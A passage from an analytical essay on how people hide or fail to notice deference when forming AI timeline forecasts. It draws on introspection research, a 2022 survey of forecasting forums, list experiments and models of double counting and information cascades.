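18 × [*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ 2] = 10.55

This gives an *f* of about 0.17, or roughly three proposals out of 18. So students who said the proposals' content mattered more than the panel were probably right. Since the two records matched the panel equally often, students had no good reason to rate the other person as more influenced. But we can't tell whether they underestimated the panel's influence on themselves or overestimated it on the other person. Cohen's experiments are better evidence that people underestimate influence on themselves, because the influence he measured was so large.

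Pronin and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call the *introspection illusion*. People judge others partly by their actions, but judge themselves mostly by what they remember thinking. The researchers tested this with 64 Stanford students. Half read three political proposals along with each party's supposed position, wrote down every thought they had while reading, and then voted. Each of the other students read one voter's thoughts, votes and party affiliation.

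On average, voters sided with their party on 2.38 of the three proposals and rated its influence on them at 3.97 out of 7. Student observers who had read the voters' written thoughts rated that influence at 4.84. Voters who had written more thoughts about their party also rated its influence higher (a correlation of 0.58), but the observers' ratings were almost unrelated to the number of those thoughts (0.06).

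Like the voters, a reader who wonders whether a famous forecaster's name swayed her will probably try to remember thinking "he is famous, so he must be right", find no such thought, and conclude that the name had no effect. But she would also find no such thought if the name had made her less critical without her noticing.

### Economists who say that only content should count

Experienced academics also have trouble separating an argument from its source, though students might be unusually poor at it. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) surveyed 2,425 economists in 19 countries, most of them academics with doctorates in economics. The participants rated their agreement with 15 statements by prominent economists on topics such as intellectual property and globalisation. For each statement, Javdani and Chang randomly showed each participant a mainstream economist's name,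 the name of someone further from the mainstream, or no name.

Replacing the mainstream name with a less mainstream one reduced agreement by 7.3%, or 0.22 standard deviations. Removing the name reduced it by 11.3%, or 0.35 standard deviations, and agreement fell for all 15 statements. Students in the stock-price experiment had given an unlabelled forecast nearly as much weight as an analyst's, but economists seem to have been more doubtful of an unattributed claim.

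At the end of the survey, 82% of the economists said that people should evaluate a statement only by its content, 18% said that content and author should both count, and 0.5% chose the author alone. If only the 18.5% who thought authors should count had responded to the missing names, their agreement would have had to fall by about 1.9 standard deviations on average (0.35 ÷ 0.185) to produce the whole effect. That seems far too large, so many of the economists who said that only content should count must have responded to the names too.

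However, the survey asked what people ought to do, not what had influenced the participants. An economist could believe that authors shouldn't influence her while knowing that they sometimes do. The answers show that many economists didn't meet their own standard, but are weaker evidence than Cohen's that people misjudge what influenced them.

A well-known economist's name might also be legitimate evidence that a statement is true. In an earlier version of the paper, Javdani and Chang (2019) looked for signs that participants were using names this way and found none. Changing or removing the name didn't affect how confident economists were in their ratings. It also affected specialists in the relevant field about as much as non-specialists, though specialists should need the name less. The effect varied considerably with the economists' politics. These results suggest that bias was involved,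 though some participants may still have used the names sensibly.

### When people overstate a source's importance

People can also claim to care about a source that has no measurable effect on them. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) reports two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events, saw advice and could then revise their forecasts. The advice came from humans or algorithms, and the second study added a combination of the two. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they liked the combined advice best on both subjects.

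Participants' stated preferences for advice from people or algorithms made no difference to how persuasive the advice was. Those who said they trusted people more than algorithms on politics, for example, were no more likely to be persuaded by people. Participants were influenced more by how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

Researchers who study only stated preferences may reach the wrong conclusion about influence. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets point out that studies of whether people favour human or algorithmic forecasts have produced opposite results. They suggest the results could differ because some researchers asked people which forecasts they preferred, while others measured how much people used the advice.

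Himmelstein and Budescu's result fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory well. "I trust people on politics" and "I judged the policy on its details" both sound reasonable, and people may say either without having observed what changed their minds. But Himmelstein and Budescu compared types of adviser rather than individuals who differed in fame, so their result doesn't show that people overstate how much they defer to prominent forecasters.

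### How deference comes to look like persuasion

Suppose a reader expects AGI in 2045. A researcher she admires tells her it will arrive by 2032, because the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months. If a stranger had made this argument, she would have asked whether the tests resemble real work and why the trend should continue. Because she trusts the researcher, she assumes he has good answers. She understands his explanation well enough to repeat it, and changes her forecast to 2035.

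A week later, a friend asks why she now expects AGI so soon. She explains the trend, because she remembers thinking about it and it sounds like a good reason. She doesn't mention the researcher, because she never consciously decided to trust him. Each time she repeats the argument, it becomes more familiar, and she may find it easier to believe that it alone convinced her.

This is disguised deference. She may well have understood the argument without testing it. Cohen's results suggest how trust can change the way an argument looks, and Pronin's suggest why she wouldn't notice. No experiment discussed here follows a person through the whole process, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

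Some people do recognise it in themselves. In the discussion of *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, one commenter admitted to doing something like this "loads". Another had read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014–15 and felt his case for the danger of AI made sense, but said they were mostly deferring to him because they had noticed how much smarter he was on the subject.

Trust can also affect a reader's forecast by determining which arguments she hears. Suppose there are six arguments that AGI will arrive by 2035 and six against. Each argument for should multiply her odds by 1.5, and each argument against should divide them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds and hears all twelve, she should stay at 50%. But if the researcher she trusts tells her only four of the arguments for and one against, her odds will rise to 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%.

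She could reach 77% without deferring to the researcher on any of the five arguments, by judging each one correctly and ignoring his reputation. But she would have relied on him to select the arguments fairly. If she had instead admired a sceptic who told her four arguments against and one in favour, she would have ended up at 23%. In either case, she could truthfully say that the arguments had convinced her.

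This can happen even if the researcher is honest. He may have forgotten the objections or never heard them, since his own friends also select which arguments they pass on. The commenter who first described disguised deference recommended adjusting for these filters, but that requires some idea of which arguments are missing. Keeping one's independent impression separate from one's all-things-considered view might help, though the same commenter warned that the two tend to "bleed into each other over time". If she is like Bem and McConnell's participants, she may not notice when that happens.

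### How much a self-report is worth

Psychologists have disputed Nisbett and Wilson's conclusions for decades. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treated their debate with Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon over verbal reports as typical of a polarised field. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed because it was perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, but nobody had an active programme of experiments continuing its work.

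Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are sometimes right about what influenced them. They attributed this to people applying a general theory that happened to be correct, but an accurate report is useful however people arrive at it. Even Pronin's explanation of the introspection illusion relies partly on self-reports. Her team asked participants whether they had considered their thoughts or their votes when judging their own conformity, and those who said they had paid more attention to their votes did base their judgements more closely on them. So people seem to know something about how they reach a judgement, even if they miss important influences on it.

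Asking people for their thoughts as they read might produce better reports than asking for an explanation afterwards, because they would have less to remember and less time to invent reasons. But the Stanford voters wrote down their thoughts while reading and still saw less party influence in their votes than observers did.

When someone says of an AI forecast, "I was convinced by the arguments," that should count as only weak evidence that the arguments convinced them, because many people who deferred would say the same thing. Suppose 95% of people who were persuaded by arguments would say it, and 80% of those who deferred would too. Hearing it would then multiply the odds that someone was persuaded by arguments by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, which would raise a 50% probability to about 54%.

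Admitting to deference would be much stronger evidence under the same assumptions. Of those who deferred, 20% would admit it, while 5% of those persuaded by arguments would wrongly say they had deferred. An admission would therefore quadruple the odds that someone had deferred, raising a 50% chance to 80%. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI forecasts. If people often overstate a forecaster's influence on them, as Himmelstein and Budescu's participants overstated the importance of their preferred kind of adviser, an admission would be weaker evidence.

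These experiments also don't justify telling a particular person that she deferred. Cohen could show that party labels changed the average opinion in a group, but he couldn't identify which students would have answered differently without them. Someone who expects AGI soon may think sceptics are just repeating Gary Marcus, while the sceptics may think she is just repeating Kokotajlo. Cohen's students were similarly quick to see influence in their opponents. Neither side has much evidence for its accusation without knowing what the other person would have forecast if the same arguments had come from someone else.

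## Whom people say they defer to on AI timelines, and why some do not say

Usually the only way to find out whether someone worked out a forecast or borrowed it is to ask. In October 2022, Sam Clarke suspected that everything his community knew about AI timelines came from about ten people, so he wrote *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* to get people to say whose views they were repeating. At Kokotajlo's suggestion, he added a survey that took thirty seconds. Nobody appears to have repeated it, so the best data on whom people defer to are four years old and come from two internet forums.

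### The 2022 survey

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, who named the people they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Anyone who saw the post about the survey could take part. Respondents could also name themselves, meaning that they relied on their own independent impression. Clarke added up the answers in two ways.

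He first counted how often each name appeared in any position. "Myself" and Ajeya Cotra each appeared at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, came next, each with at least about twice as many mentions as anyone below them.

Clarke then gave a name three points for each first choice, two for each second choice and one for each third choice. This can change the order a good deal. A forecaster whom six people name third has more mentions than one whom three people name first, but fewer points (six against nine). In the survey, the order changed only slightly and the same two groups stayed on top, so Cotra's lead didn't come from people adding her as an afterthought.

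Some of these forecasters rely on similar assumptions, so Clarke also grouped them. He put Cotra, her best-known report, Karnofsky and Christiano into an "Open Philanthropy" cluster, and Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute into another. Kokotajlo and respondents' own views each formed a separate cluster, and everyone else went into a fifth. Clarke suspected that some people in this last group were deferring to people in the other clusters. If so, some respondents who named someone in the fifth cluster may have been deferring indirectly to Cotra.

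The clusters don't show what dates people believed. Cotra's report estimates how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. She based the estimate on biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much. According to a review by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, the report's model had a median of 2052. Cotra later updated her own median to 2040, while Karnofsky gave about a 50% chance by 2060. Two people could therefore name the same cluster and hold dates twenty years apart, and two who both named Cotra could differ by twelve years if one had missed her update.

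Epoch AI also asked its staff how likely each of several forecasters and groups was to be well calibrated on this question, then turned the answers into weights. The forecasts date from around the time of Clarke's survey.

| Source | Staff's weight | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 40% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 23% | 2039 |
| Cotra | 17% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky | 12% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers | 8% | 2059 |

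Epoch AI's staff gave 71% of their weight to groups and 29% to the two individuals. Clarke's respondents mostly named individuals, and they gave Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers less weight than he had expected. This might mean people follow prominent individuals more than they would if they rated everyone's reliability. But the comparison is rough, because Epoch AI chose which forecasts to include and left out Kokotajlo's because he had explained it in less detail. Its staff also rated explicit models separately and gave half of the total weight to Cotra's, which suggests they relied on her more than the table shows.

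### Why the survey measures claimed deference

Clarke's survey respondents were volunteers, and he doubted that they represented even the users of the two forums. It is unclear which way this biased the results. A post urging people to admit that they defer probably attracted some who don't mind admitting it. But the answer "myself" was more popular than Clarke had expected, and he wondered whether people with independent impressions had been keener to respond because "it's cool to say you have inside views".

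The survey also didn't ask how much weight respondents gave to each name. Suppose two people each expect AGI in 2060 on their own reasoning, and both list themselves first, a forecaster who says 2040 second, and one who says 2030 third. If one gives her own date 90% of the weight and the others 5% each, her average is about 2058. If the other splits the weight 40–30–30, his average is 2045. Their survey answers would be identical, even though other people's forecasts moved her date by about two years and his by fifteen.

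Respondents also had to decide what counted as an independent impression. Nanda, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, describes deferring and thinking for oneself as the ends of a spectrum. His example is someone who expects human-level AI in about thirty years because she thinks computing power is the main constraint and Cotra's method puts the date there. Asked why she thinks computing power is the constraint, she cites some rough arguments about past trends and says that many smart people believe it. She could honestly have answered "myself", "Cotra" or "many smart people".

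A commenter on Clarke's results thought that respondents might also have misreported their deference. People like to give answers that make them look good, and the commenter suspected they might do so even anonymously, to avoid admitting to themselves that they had no independent view. The commenter suggested that the survey's real question was "Who do people claim to defer to?"

One LessWrong user commented that they couldn't remember answering "inside view" but thought they probably had, because they were "overly eager" at the time to claim one. They actually had confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the surrounding group. Even when they seemed to have a separate opinion, it owed a lot to Cotra saying 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo saying five or seven years. This is only one person's recollection, but it shows how wanting to look independent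 and failing to notice deference can both lead someone to answer "inside view."

The number of people who answered "myself" is therefore the least reliable result. The order of the other names is probably better evidence, because someone willing to admit following Karnofsky has little reason to say Cotra instead. Some names may still sound more respectable than others, so a person might cite Cotra, who had published a long technical report, rather than a flatmate.

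### Whom people have cited since

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much less direct. Kokotajlo is far better known now than when he came in the middle of Clarke's list. A Guardian headline about changes to the AI Futures Project's forecasts began "Leading AI expert", although a team made them. The forecasters complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that this article and others contained substantial errors, and asked readers not to assume they represented the team's views accurately. A reader who deferred to the "leading AI expert" may therefore have adopted a forecast that nobody at the project had made.

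Yudkowsky also remains influential, or at least people still argue about how influential he should be. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), TsviBT, the pen name of a researcher who has mentored many newcomers to the field, called him the best strategic thinker on the risk that AGI will destroy humanity. A commenter disagreed and proposed the computer scientist Stuart Russell instead. But they were arguing about strategy, and people who trust someone's strategic thinking may still ignore his timelines.

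None of this can replace a survey, because headlines show whom journalists find quotable and forum arguments show only whom a few dozen vocal people have in mind. Kokotajlo would probably do better in a new survey than he did in 2022, but nobody knows by how much or who would do worse as a result.

### The prestige of thinking for oneself

The reasons people give for hiding deference come from essays, comments and interviews. These sources make it plausible that people hide it, but they don't measure how often.

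Nanda gives the best first-hand account. When he was getting into AI safety, people told him he needed to form an inside view instead of working on something because cleverer people cared about it. He came to feel it was "bad and low-status" to rely on the cleverer people's endorsement. He thought he had to work out for himself, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research would help. The stress nearly made him give up on the field.

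Nanda later decided that this was a mistake. He compares forming an inside view to doing a PhD, which takes several years and usually addresses an easier question than whether AGI threatens humanity's survival. He still tries to form his own views, but says he makes big decisions by "deferring a lot". A newcomer who hasn't reached that point has two obvious ways to escape the stress. They can admit that they are following someone and accept what they see as lower status, or they can learn the arguments well enough to repeat them as their own. Someone might choose the second to protect their status, though Nanda doesn't say that he did.

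The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked participants to answer from their own model of the world as far as possible and to avoid deferring to others. This request is sensible if the aim is to avoid hearing the same opinion repeatedly. But an interviewee who has only borrowed opinions must then either say so or present them as his own, and the interviewer may not be able to tell borrowed opinions from independent ones.

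*The Seeker's Game* describes similar pressures in Berkeley, where many AI safety researchers live. Its author visited in February 2023, formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked casually with about thirty. The anecdotes come from about ten of these people, under invented names. "Richard" said that when he asked others about their decisions, they gave him arguments about the subject and seemed to play down social reasons. "Hamlet" avoided asking stupid questions because he feared that potential mentors would dismiss him. People who can't ask basic questions will find it hard to stop deferring, and wanting to seem clever will make it hard for them to admit that they defer.

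Another interviewee, "Adrian", developed his ideas by free association and then added "citations, rationalisations and legible arguments" before posting them on LessWrong. The ideas were his own, but he hid how he had reached them because he expected readers to dismiss his method. People can presumably hide deference in the same way, by adding arguments to ideas they took from someone else. However, none of these three people was talking about AI timelines in particular, and the author chose some anecdotes because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising.

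### Having to defend a claim or drop it

In some communities, people are expected to defend their claims when challenged or change their minds. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, TsviBT's sequel to his essay on the problem, argues that this norm pushes people into pretending. Suppose someone forecasts AGI by 2035 because she trusts Kokotajlo, and a sceptic gives her three reasons to doubt it. She can't answer them, but Kokotajlo may well be able to, so she has no good reason to abandon her forecast.

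TsviBT thinks this leaves her with unattractive choices. She can avoid communities that have the norm, do a lot of research whenever a sceptic challenges her, or fake a coherent position. Faking takes the least effort at first, but it gets harder if the sceptic asks follow-up questions. TsviBT would rather she said that she hasn't looked into the matter deeply, that she trusts Kokotajlo on it, and that the sceptic should raise any objections with Kokotajlo. This works only if the sceptic accepts it as a respectable answer.

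The norm is useful because it stops people from making claims they refuse to justify and brings good counterarguments into the open. One commenter on TsviBT's earlier essay thought it healthy to give the best arguments for a position even if they aren't why one holds it, since people often have accurate intuitions they can't explain. The commenter suggested saying, in effect, "I believe this because of A, which is hard to discuss, but here is the best argument I know." TsviBT agreed. On this view, the reader can argue vigorously for Kokotajlo's forecast without misleading anyone, as long as she also says where she got it.

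### The expectation of personal conviction

*The problem of graceful deference* describes in the most detail how a person might come to hide deference. Its main example is reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology to influence the traits of future children. TsviBT supports reprogenetics and often finds that people raise an objection, fail to answer his reply, and then raise a different one.

TsviBT imagines that such a person may recognise reprogenetics as genetic engineering and remember that other people oppose it. The person hasn't thought about the subject and doesn't want to risk disagreeing with them, so he says that it is bad. So far he has only deferred, which TsviBT thinks is usually right on a moral question where one's society has a strong view and one hasn't thought much about it.

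But it would be awkward for the person to say he opposes reprogenetics because others do. People expect him to have a deep moral commitment of his own, and he might get into trouble if he admitted he had none. So he makes up reasons. They can be vague or contradict each other, and he can drop one as soon as somebody refutes it, because his opinion never depended on it.

TsviBT admits that he doesn't know whether this happens in any given case. When someone keeps an opinion but changes his reasons for it, that suggests something else is supporting it. It may be a sound intuition that he hasn't managed to put into words, or a determination to oppose the technology whatever anyone says. TsviBT is also describing people who disagree with him, and people readily see conformity in their opponents.

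It is less obvious that people expect personal conviction about a date. Someone can say "I just use the Metaculus median" without seeming immoral. People probably expect conviction more when someone has acted on the forecast. If she has left a career in medicine because she thinks AGI is five years away, her family will want a better reason than "Daniel Kokotajlo said so", and she may want one too. TsviBT thinks that people spend most of the money and effort for reducing existential risk on the assumption that AGI is less than a decade away, and that this consensus is partly unreal because many who share it are following one another. He offers no count to support this.

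### An admission about decision theory

TsviBT's example from his own life is more persuasive because he had nothing obvious to gain by telling it. In 2016 he was working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. When people asked why, he said that a better theory would show what kinds of agents are possible, which would help researchers understand how to set an AI's values. He now wishes he had begun with "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that and it seems interesting", and then added that he knew mathematics.

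He still considers the long explanation true and useful, so he hadn't lied to anyone. But his listeners would have thought that another capable person had looked at the options and independently settled on decision theory. He doesn't say whether he knew in 2016 that Yudkowsky was the main reason and left it out, or worked it out later. If he worked it out later, the new explanation could also be a plausible guess of the kind Nisbett and Wilson described.

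Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory and AI risk for many years, asked in the comments why TsviBT and others had deferred to Yudkowsky at all. He thought Yudkowsky had made strategic mistakes that were obvious even then, and that anyone planning a career in the field could have studied the strategic questions first. He suggested several causes, including youth, a natural wish to defer, Yudkowsky's very confident style, and being paid by an organisation Yudkowsky had founded. TsviBT replied that strategy was too hard for a beginner to master, but agreed that people naturally defer to stay in step with their group. He had thought that being paid gave him more of an obligation *not* to defer.

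That last answer suggests another reason for keeping quiet. If an organisation pays someone for independent judgement, admitting that he borrowed his views from its founder means admitting that he isn't doing part of his job. TsviBT doesn't say this affected him, but it could easily affect other professional researchers and forecasters.

### Silence for ordinary reasons

People may also fail to name their sources because they have forgotten them or can't be bothered. *Tools for deferring gracefully* acknowledges that keeping track of where one heard something takes effort, though TsviBT thinks people also leave sources out to sound smart.

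A commenter under Clarke's original post said he had spent a year asking people whom they relied on for their timelines and mostly got no answer. He granted that long online conversations can be tedious, but said hardly anyone even told him they were too busy. He also said that around 2018, more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach some new capability, which they believed because smart people they trusted had said so. He asked a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later, but he had needed two rounds of questions to find a name, and he recalled that hardly anyone could or would explain the reasoning behind the prediction. Some of them may not have thought the source worth mentioning.

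It isn't clear that people interested in AI risk are unusually secretive about deference, either. In another forum discussion, one participant thought that effective altruists deferred no more than the graduate and law students she had known, and were much more likely to say so. Elsewhere, she said, people would just say "I think X". Someone else replied that being open about deference can impress outsiders without making anybody more accurate. If that is right, admitting to deference carries prestige in some circles, and a few people may exaggerate how much they defer to seem modest.

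### How a list experiment could count the people who hide it

If 30% of people say they defer, the other 70% include some who don't, some who do but won't say so, and some who do but haven't noticed. Survey researchers use a method called a *list experiment* to estimate how many people know the embarrassing answer but won't give it. Nobody appears to have tried this on AI timelines.

The researcher divides people at random into two groups. Everyone in the control group sees four harmless statements, such as:

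- I have changed my AI forecast in the past year.
- I have used a forecasting website.
- I have bet money on AI progress.
- I have taken a course in machine learning.

The control group sees four statements and reports how many are true of them, without saying which. The treatment group does the same with a fifth statement added: "I hold my AI forecast mainly because someone I trust holds it." A person who answers "three" does not reveal whether the fifth statement is one of them, so she can count it without embarrassment.

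Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the control group's average is 1.8 and the treatment group's is 2.3. Because the researcher formed the groups at random, the four harmless statements should contribute about 1.8 in both. The fifth statement adds one for each person it applies to and nothing for anyone else, so the average it adds is the share of people who count it:

2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5, or 50%

If 50% of a group know that they defer, but only 30% of a similar group say so when asked directly, then about 20% know that they defer and hide it. That is two-fifths of everyone who knows.

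The calculation works only if people count honestly and the fifth statement doesn't change how they treat the other four. Someone to whom all five statements apply may answer "four", because "five" would reveal that the fifth statement is true of her. If 5% of the treatment group did this, their average would fall from 2.3 to 2.25 and the estimate from 50% to 45%. The researcher can reduce this problem by including a harmless statement that is true of hardly anyone.

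A list experiment also needs many more people than a direct question does, because the harmless statements add random variation. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about one statement, splitting Clarke's 91 respondents into two groups would give a margin of error of about 41 percentage points, so an estimate of 50% could mean anything from 9% to 91%. Reducing the margin to 10 points would require about 770 people in each group, or roughly seventeen times as many respondents in total as Clarke had.

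Even a very large list experiment would miss disguised deference. A person who doesn't know that she deferred will think the fifth statement is false and leave it out of her count. The table adds an invented figure of 25% for people like her.

| Group | Share | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defers and says so | 30% | Counts them | Counts them |
| Knows she defers but hides it | 20% | Misses them | Counts them |
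| Defers without noticing | 25% | Misses them | Misses them |
| Does not defer | 25% | – | – |

In this example, 75% of people defer, but the list experiment gives an estimate of only 50%. It may also miss some of the people the commenter on Clarke's results had in mind. Hiding a respondent's answer from the researcher protects her from other people's opinion of her, but she still has to admit to herself that the statement is true before she can count it.

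To detect deference that people don't notice, a researcher has to measure a source effect instead. A commenter under Clarke's original post proposed a survey that could be adapted for this. It would ask people for their probability of some claim about AGI, show them a probability from an expert on the subject, a professor in a different field or a layperson, and then ask for theirs again. A researcher could show everyone the same probability, attribute it at random to one of these sources, and then ask people what had changed their minds. The researcher could then compare their answers with how much each group's estimates had changed.

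## How undisclosed deference distorts a group's forecasts, and what disclosure repairs

A forecast borrowed without acknowledgment may be a good one, but the people who hear it can't tell whether it is new evidence or something they have already counted. If many members of a group borrow forecasts this way, the group can become far more confident than its evidence justifies.

### Counting one report five times

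Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1:4) that AGI will arrive by 2035. Five people who also started at 20% tell her they have recently become more confident. All five changed their minds after reading the same report, by a forecaster called Maria. The evidence in the report has a likelihood ratio of 3, so each of them is now at 3:4, or 43%.

The reader should also move to 43%, because she has learned of one piece of evidence. But if nobody mentions Maria, she may think that five people found five separate pieces of evidence, and multiply her odds by 3 five times:

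(1 ÷ 4) × 3⁵ = 243 ÷ 4

Odds of 243:4 are a probability of about 98%, so she is now almost certain that AGI will arrive by 2035, after talking to five people who each think it probably won't. She has counted the same report five times, a mistake called *double counting*. Few people multiply odds in their heads, but hearing similar dates from several acquaintances could easily have much the same effect.

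Double counting also makes the reader harder to correct. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Clarke worried that people's timelines would be "too resilient" because they think they have more evidence than they do. If a new finding exactly cancelled Maria's report, the reader should return to 20%, but she would fall only from odds of 243:4 to 81:4, or 95%.

TsviBT made a similar point in *Dangers of deference* (2022) and added that the problem grows when people choose whom to follow by how many others already follow them. Maria's five readers would then attract more readers to her report, and each new reader would look like further support for it.

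Even careful forecasters can count their own work as independent evidence. The AI Futures Project's April update treated the early dates expected by some AI company researchers as slight evidence that an Automated Coder would arrive early. If any of those researchers got their dates from *AI 2027*, part of that evidence was the project's own forecast.

### What twenty forecasters are worth

With dates, people usually average forecasts instead of multiplying odds. Averaging works because some forecasters guess too early and others too late, so their errors partly cancel, which doesn't happen when all the errors are in the same direction.

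Let *n* be the number of forecasters, σ² the variance of each one's error, and ρ the average correlation between two forecasters' errors. The error of their average then has a variance of:

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*

The average of *m* independent forecasters would have an error variance of σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

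For 20 forecasters and a correlation (ρ) of 0.6, the effective number of forecasters is 20 ÷ 12.4, or about 1.6. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ.

| Correlation between errors | 20 forecasters amount to | 1,000 forecasters amount to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

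Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The simple formula assumes all the forecasters are equally accurate. The value of 0.6 for ρ is only an illustration, because nobody can calculate ρ for AGI dates until AGI arrives and the errors are known.

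Forecasters' errors can also be correlated without any deference. If twenty people independently read METR's report on Anthropic, and the estimate in it is too high, all twenty will probably expect AGI too soon. But copying strengthens the correlation. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites research by Lorenz and colleagues in which people who could see each other's predictions made more similar ones, and this similarity can make the crowd less accurate.

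People have a good reason to copy anyway, because it can make each of them more accurate. Imagine a famous forecaster whose date for AGI is typically off by 5 years and nineteen others whose dates are typically off by 10, all with independent errors. ("Typically" here means one standard deviation.) If nobody defers, the average of all twenty dates is typically off by 2.2 years. Now let each of the nineteen move 60% of the way towards the famous forecaster. Each of them halves her own error, from 10 years to 5:

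√(0.4² × 10² + 0.6² × 5²) = 5

But the group's average gets worse, even though every follower did something sensible. The famous forecaster's share of the average rises from 5% to 62%, and the average's typical error rises from 2.2 years to 3.2. The followers' dates also bunch together, with a spread of 4 years instead of 10, so the group looks more certain than before. Someone who took the dates for independent forecasts would expect their average to be off by less than a year.

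### How a cascade starts

In an *information cascade*, people copy earlier opinions and stop adding their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this can happen among perfectly rational people who have no wish to conform. In its basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new crop. The same reasoning applies if they take turns saying whether AGI will arrive by 2040.

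In a simple example, two answers are equally likely at the start. Each person has a private clue that points to the right answer 75% of the time, and hears the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review, calls the first few people Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan.

- Ann has only her own clue, so she follows it. Her clue points to yes, and she says yes.
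- Bob can tell from Ann's answer what her clue was. If his clue agrees, he says yes too. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.
- Carol hears two yeses. She knows that Ann's clue pointed to yes and that Bob's probably did. Two yeses are 4.2 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2040 as if it won't. Even if her own clue points to no, which divides the odds by 3, she is left with 1.4 to 1 in favour. She says yes whatever her clue is.
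- Dan hears three yeses, but he knows that Carol would have said yes anyway. He has learned nothing from her, so he is in exactly her position and also says yes, as does everyone after him.

Even with a thousand members, the group would have only the evidence from the first two answers, which gives odds of 4.2 to 1, or a probability of 81%. The group also ends up with the right answer 81% of the time. Ann alone would have been right 75% of the time, so the other 999 people add six percentage points. If they had all shared their clues, the group would almost certainly have been right.

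Cascades also start quickly. With clues this good, there is an 81% chance that one has begun after two people. Even with nearly worthless clues, the chance is more than 99.9% after ten people.

The distortion gets worse if a prominent person speaks first. If Ann's clue is even slightly more reliable than everyone else's and the others know it, Bob will follow her when their clues disagree, so the whole group relies on one clue. Everyone from Carol onwards would be better off if Ann were slightly less reliable than they are, because Bob would then use his own clue. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it might be best for the best-informed people to decide last, though they find it hard to see how that order would arise by itself.

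The 2021 review describes evidence of such copying outside AI. In a field experiment, professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own information. Patients waiting for a transplant have refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused those kidneys.

AI timelines fit the model only partly, because people in the model can say only yes or no, which hides most of what they know. According to a footnote in the 1992 paper, people who can choose from a continuous range of actions generally converge on the right one. If Bob gave a probability after hearing Ann, he would say 90% if his clue agreed with hers and 50% if it didn't, so Carol could work out his clue from his answer. A group whose members exchange exact probabilities in a known order therefore need not cascade.

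In practice, many people say only that they have "short timelines", or show what they believe by changing jobs. And Carol could work out Bob's clue only because she knew he had heard Ann and nobody else. Members of a forum rarely know who has listened to whom, so they are likely to count the same evidence more than once.

An observer should also be able to tell the two problems apart. People in a cascade know that most of the agreement around them is uninformative, so one public clue slightly weaker than Ann's can be enough to make them use their own clues again. People who double count think the agreement is strong evidence, so their minds should be hard to change. Clarke's worry about resilience therefore applies to double counting rather than to cascades.

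### Evidence that ten people supply everyone's timelines

Clarke traced his community's timelines to about ten people, but he hadn't counted and meant "ten" only as an example. His later survey gives this some support, since the answers were concentrated on Cotra and four other forecasters, but the names varied more than he had expected.

The survey couldn't settle the matter because its questions covered only whom each respondent relied on, not whom those people relied on in turn. A researcher could follow each chain of deference until it reached someone with their own evidence. One commenter on Clarke's first post hoped the survey would turn up "deference cycles", where two people each hold a view because the other does, and possibly neither has any evidence for it.

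Having few sources isn't necessarily bad. By the formula above, ten careful forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 amount to 5.3 independent opinions, while 91 people with a correlation of 0.6 amount to fewer than two. A group that knowingly relied on ten such forecasters would have a fairly good basis for its forecasts. Clarke complained that people seemed to think they had many more sources than they did.

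By late 2026, informed people's dates for some form of very advanced AI ranged from 2027 to 2050 and beyond, so they can't all be copying one forecaster. That spread fits another of Clarke's worries, that subgroups of people who talk to each other most will converge on similar dates without good reason. He accepted that such subgroups can be useful, because someone should be preparing for each possibility. But separate groups could also form because their members have different evidence, and nobody has shown which explanation is right.

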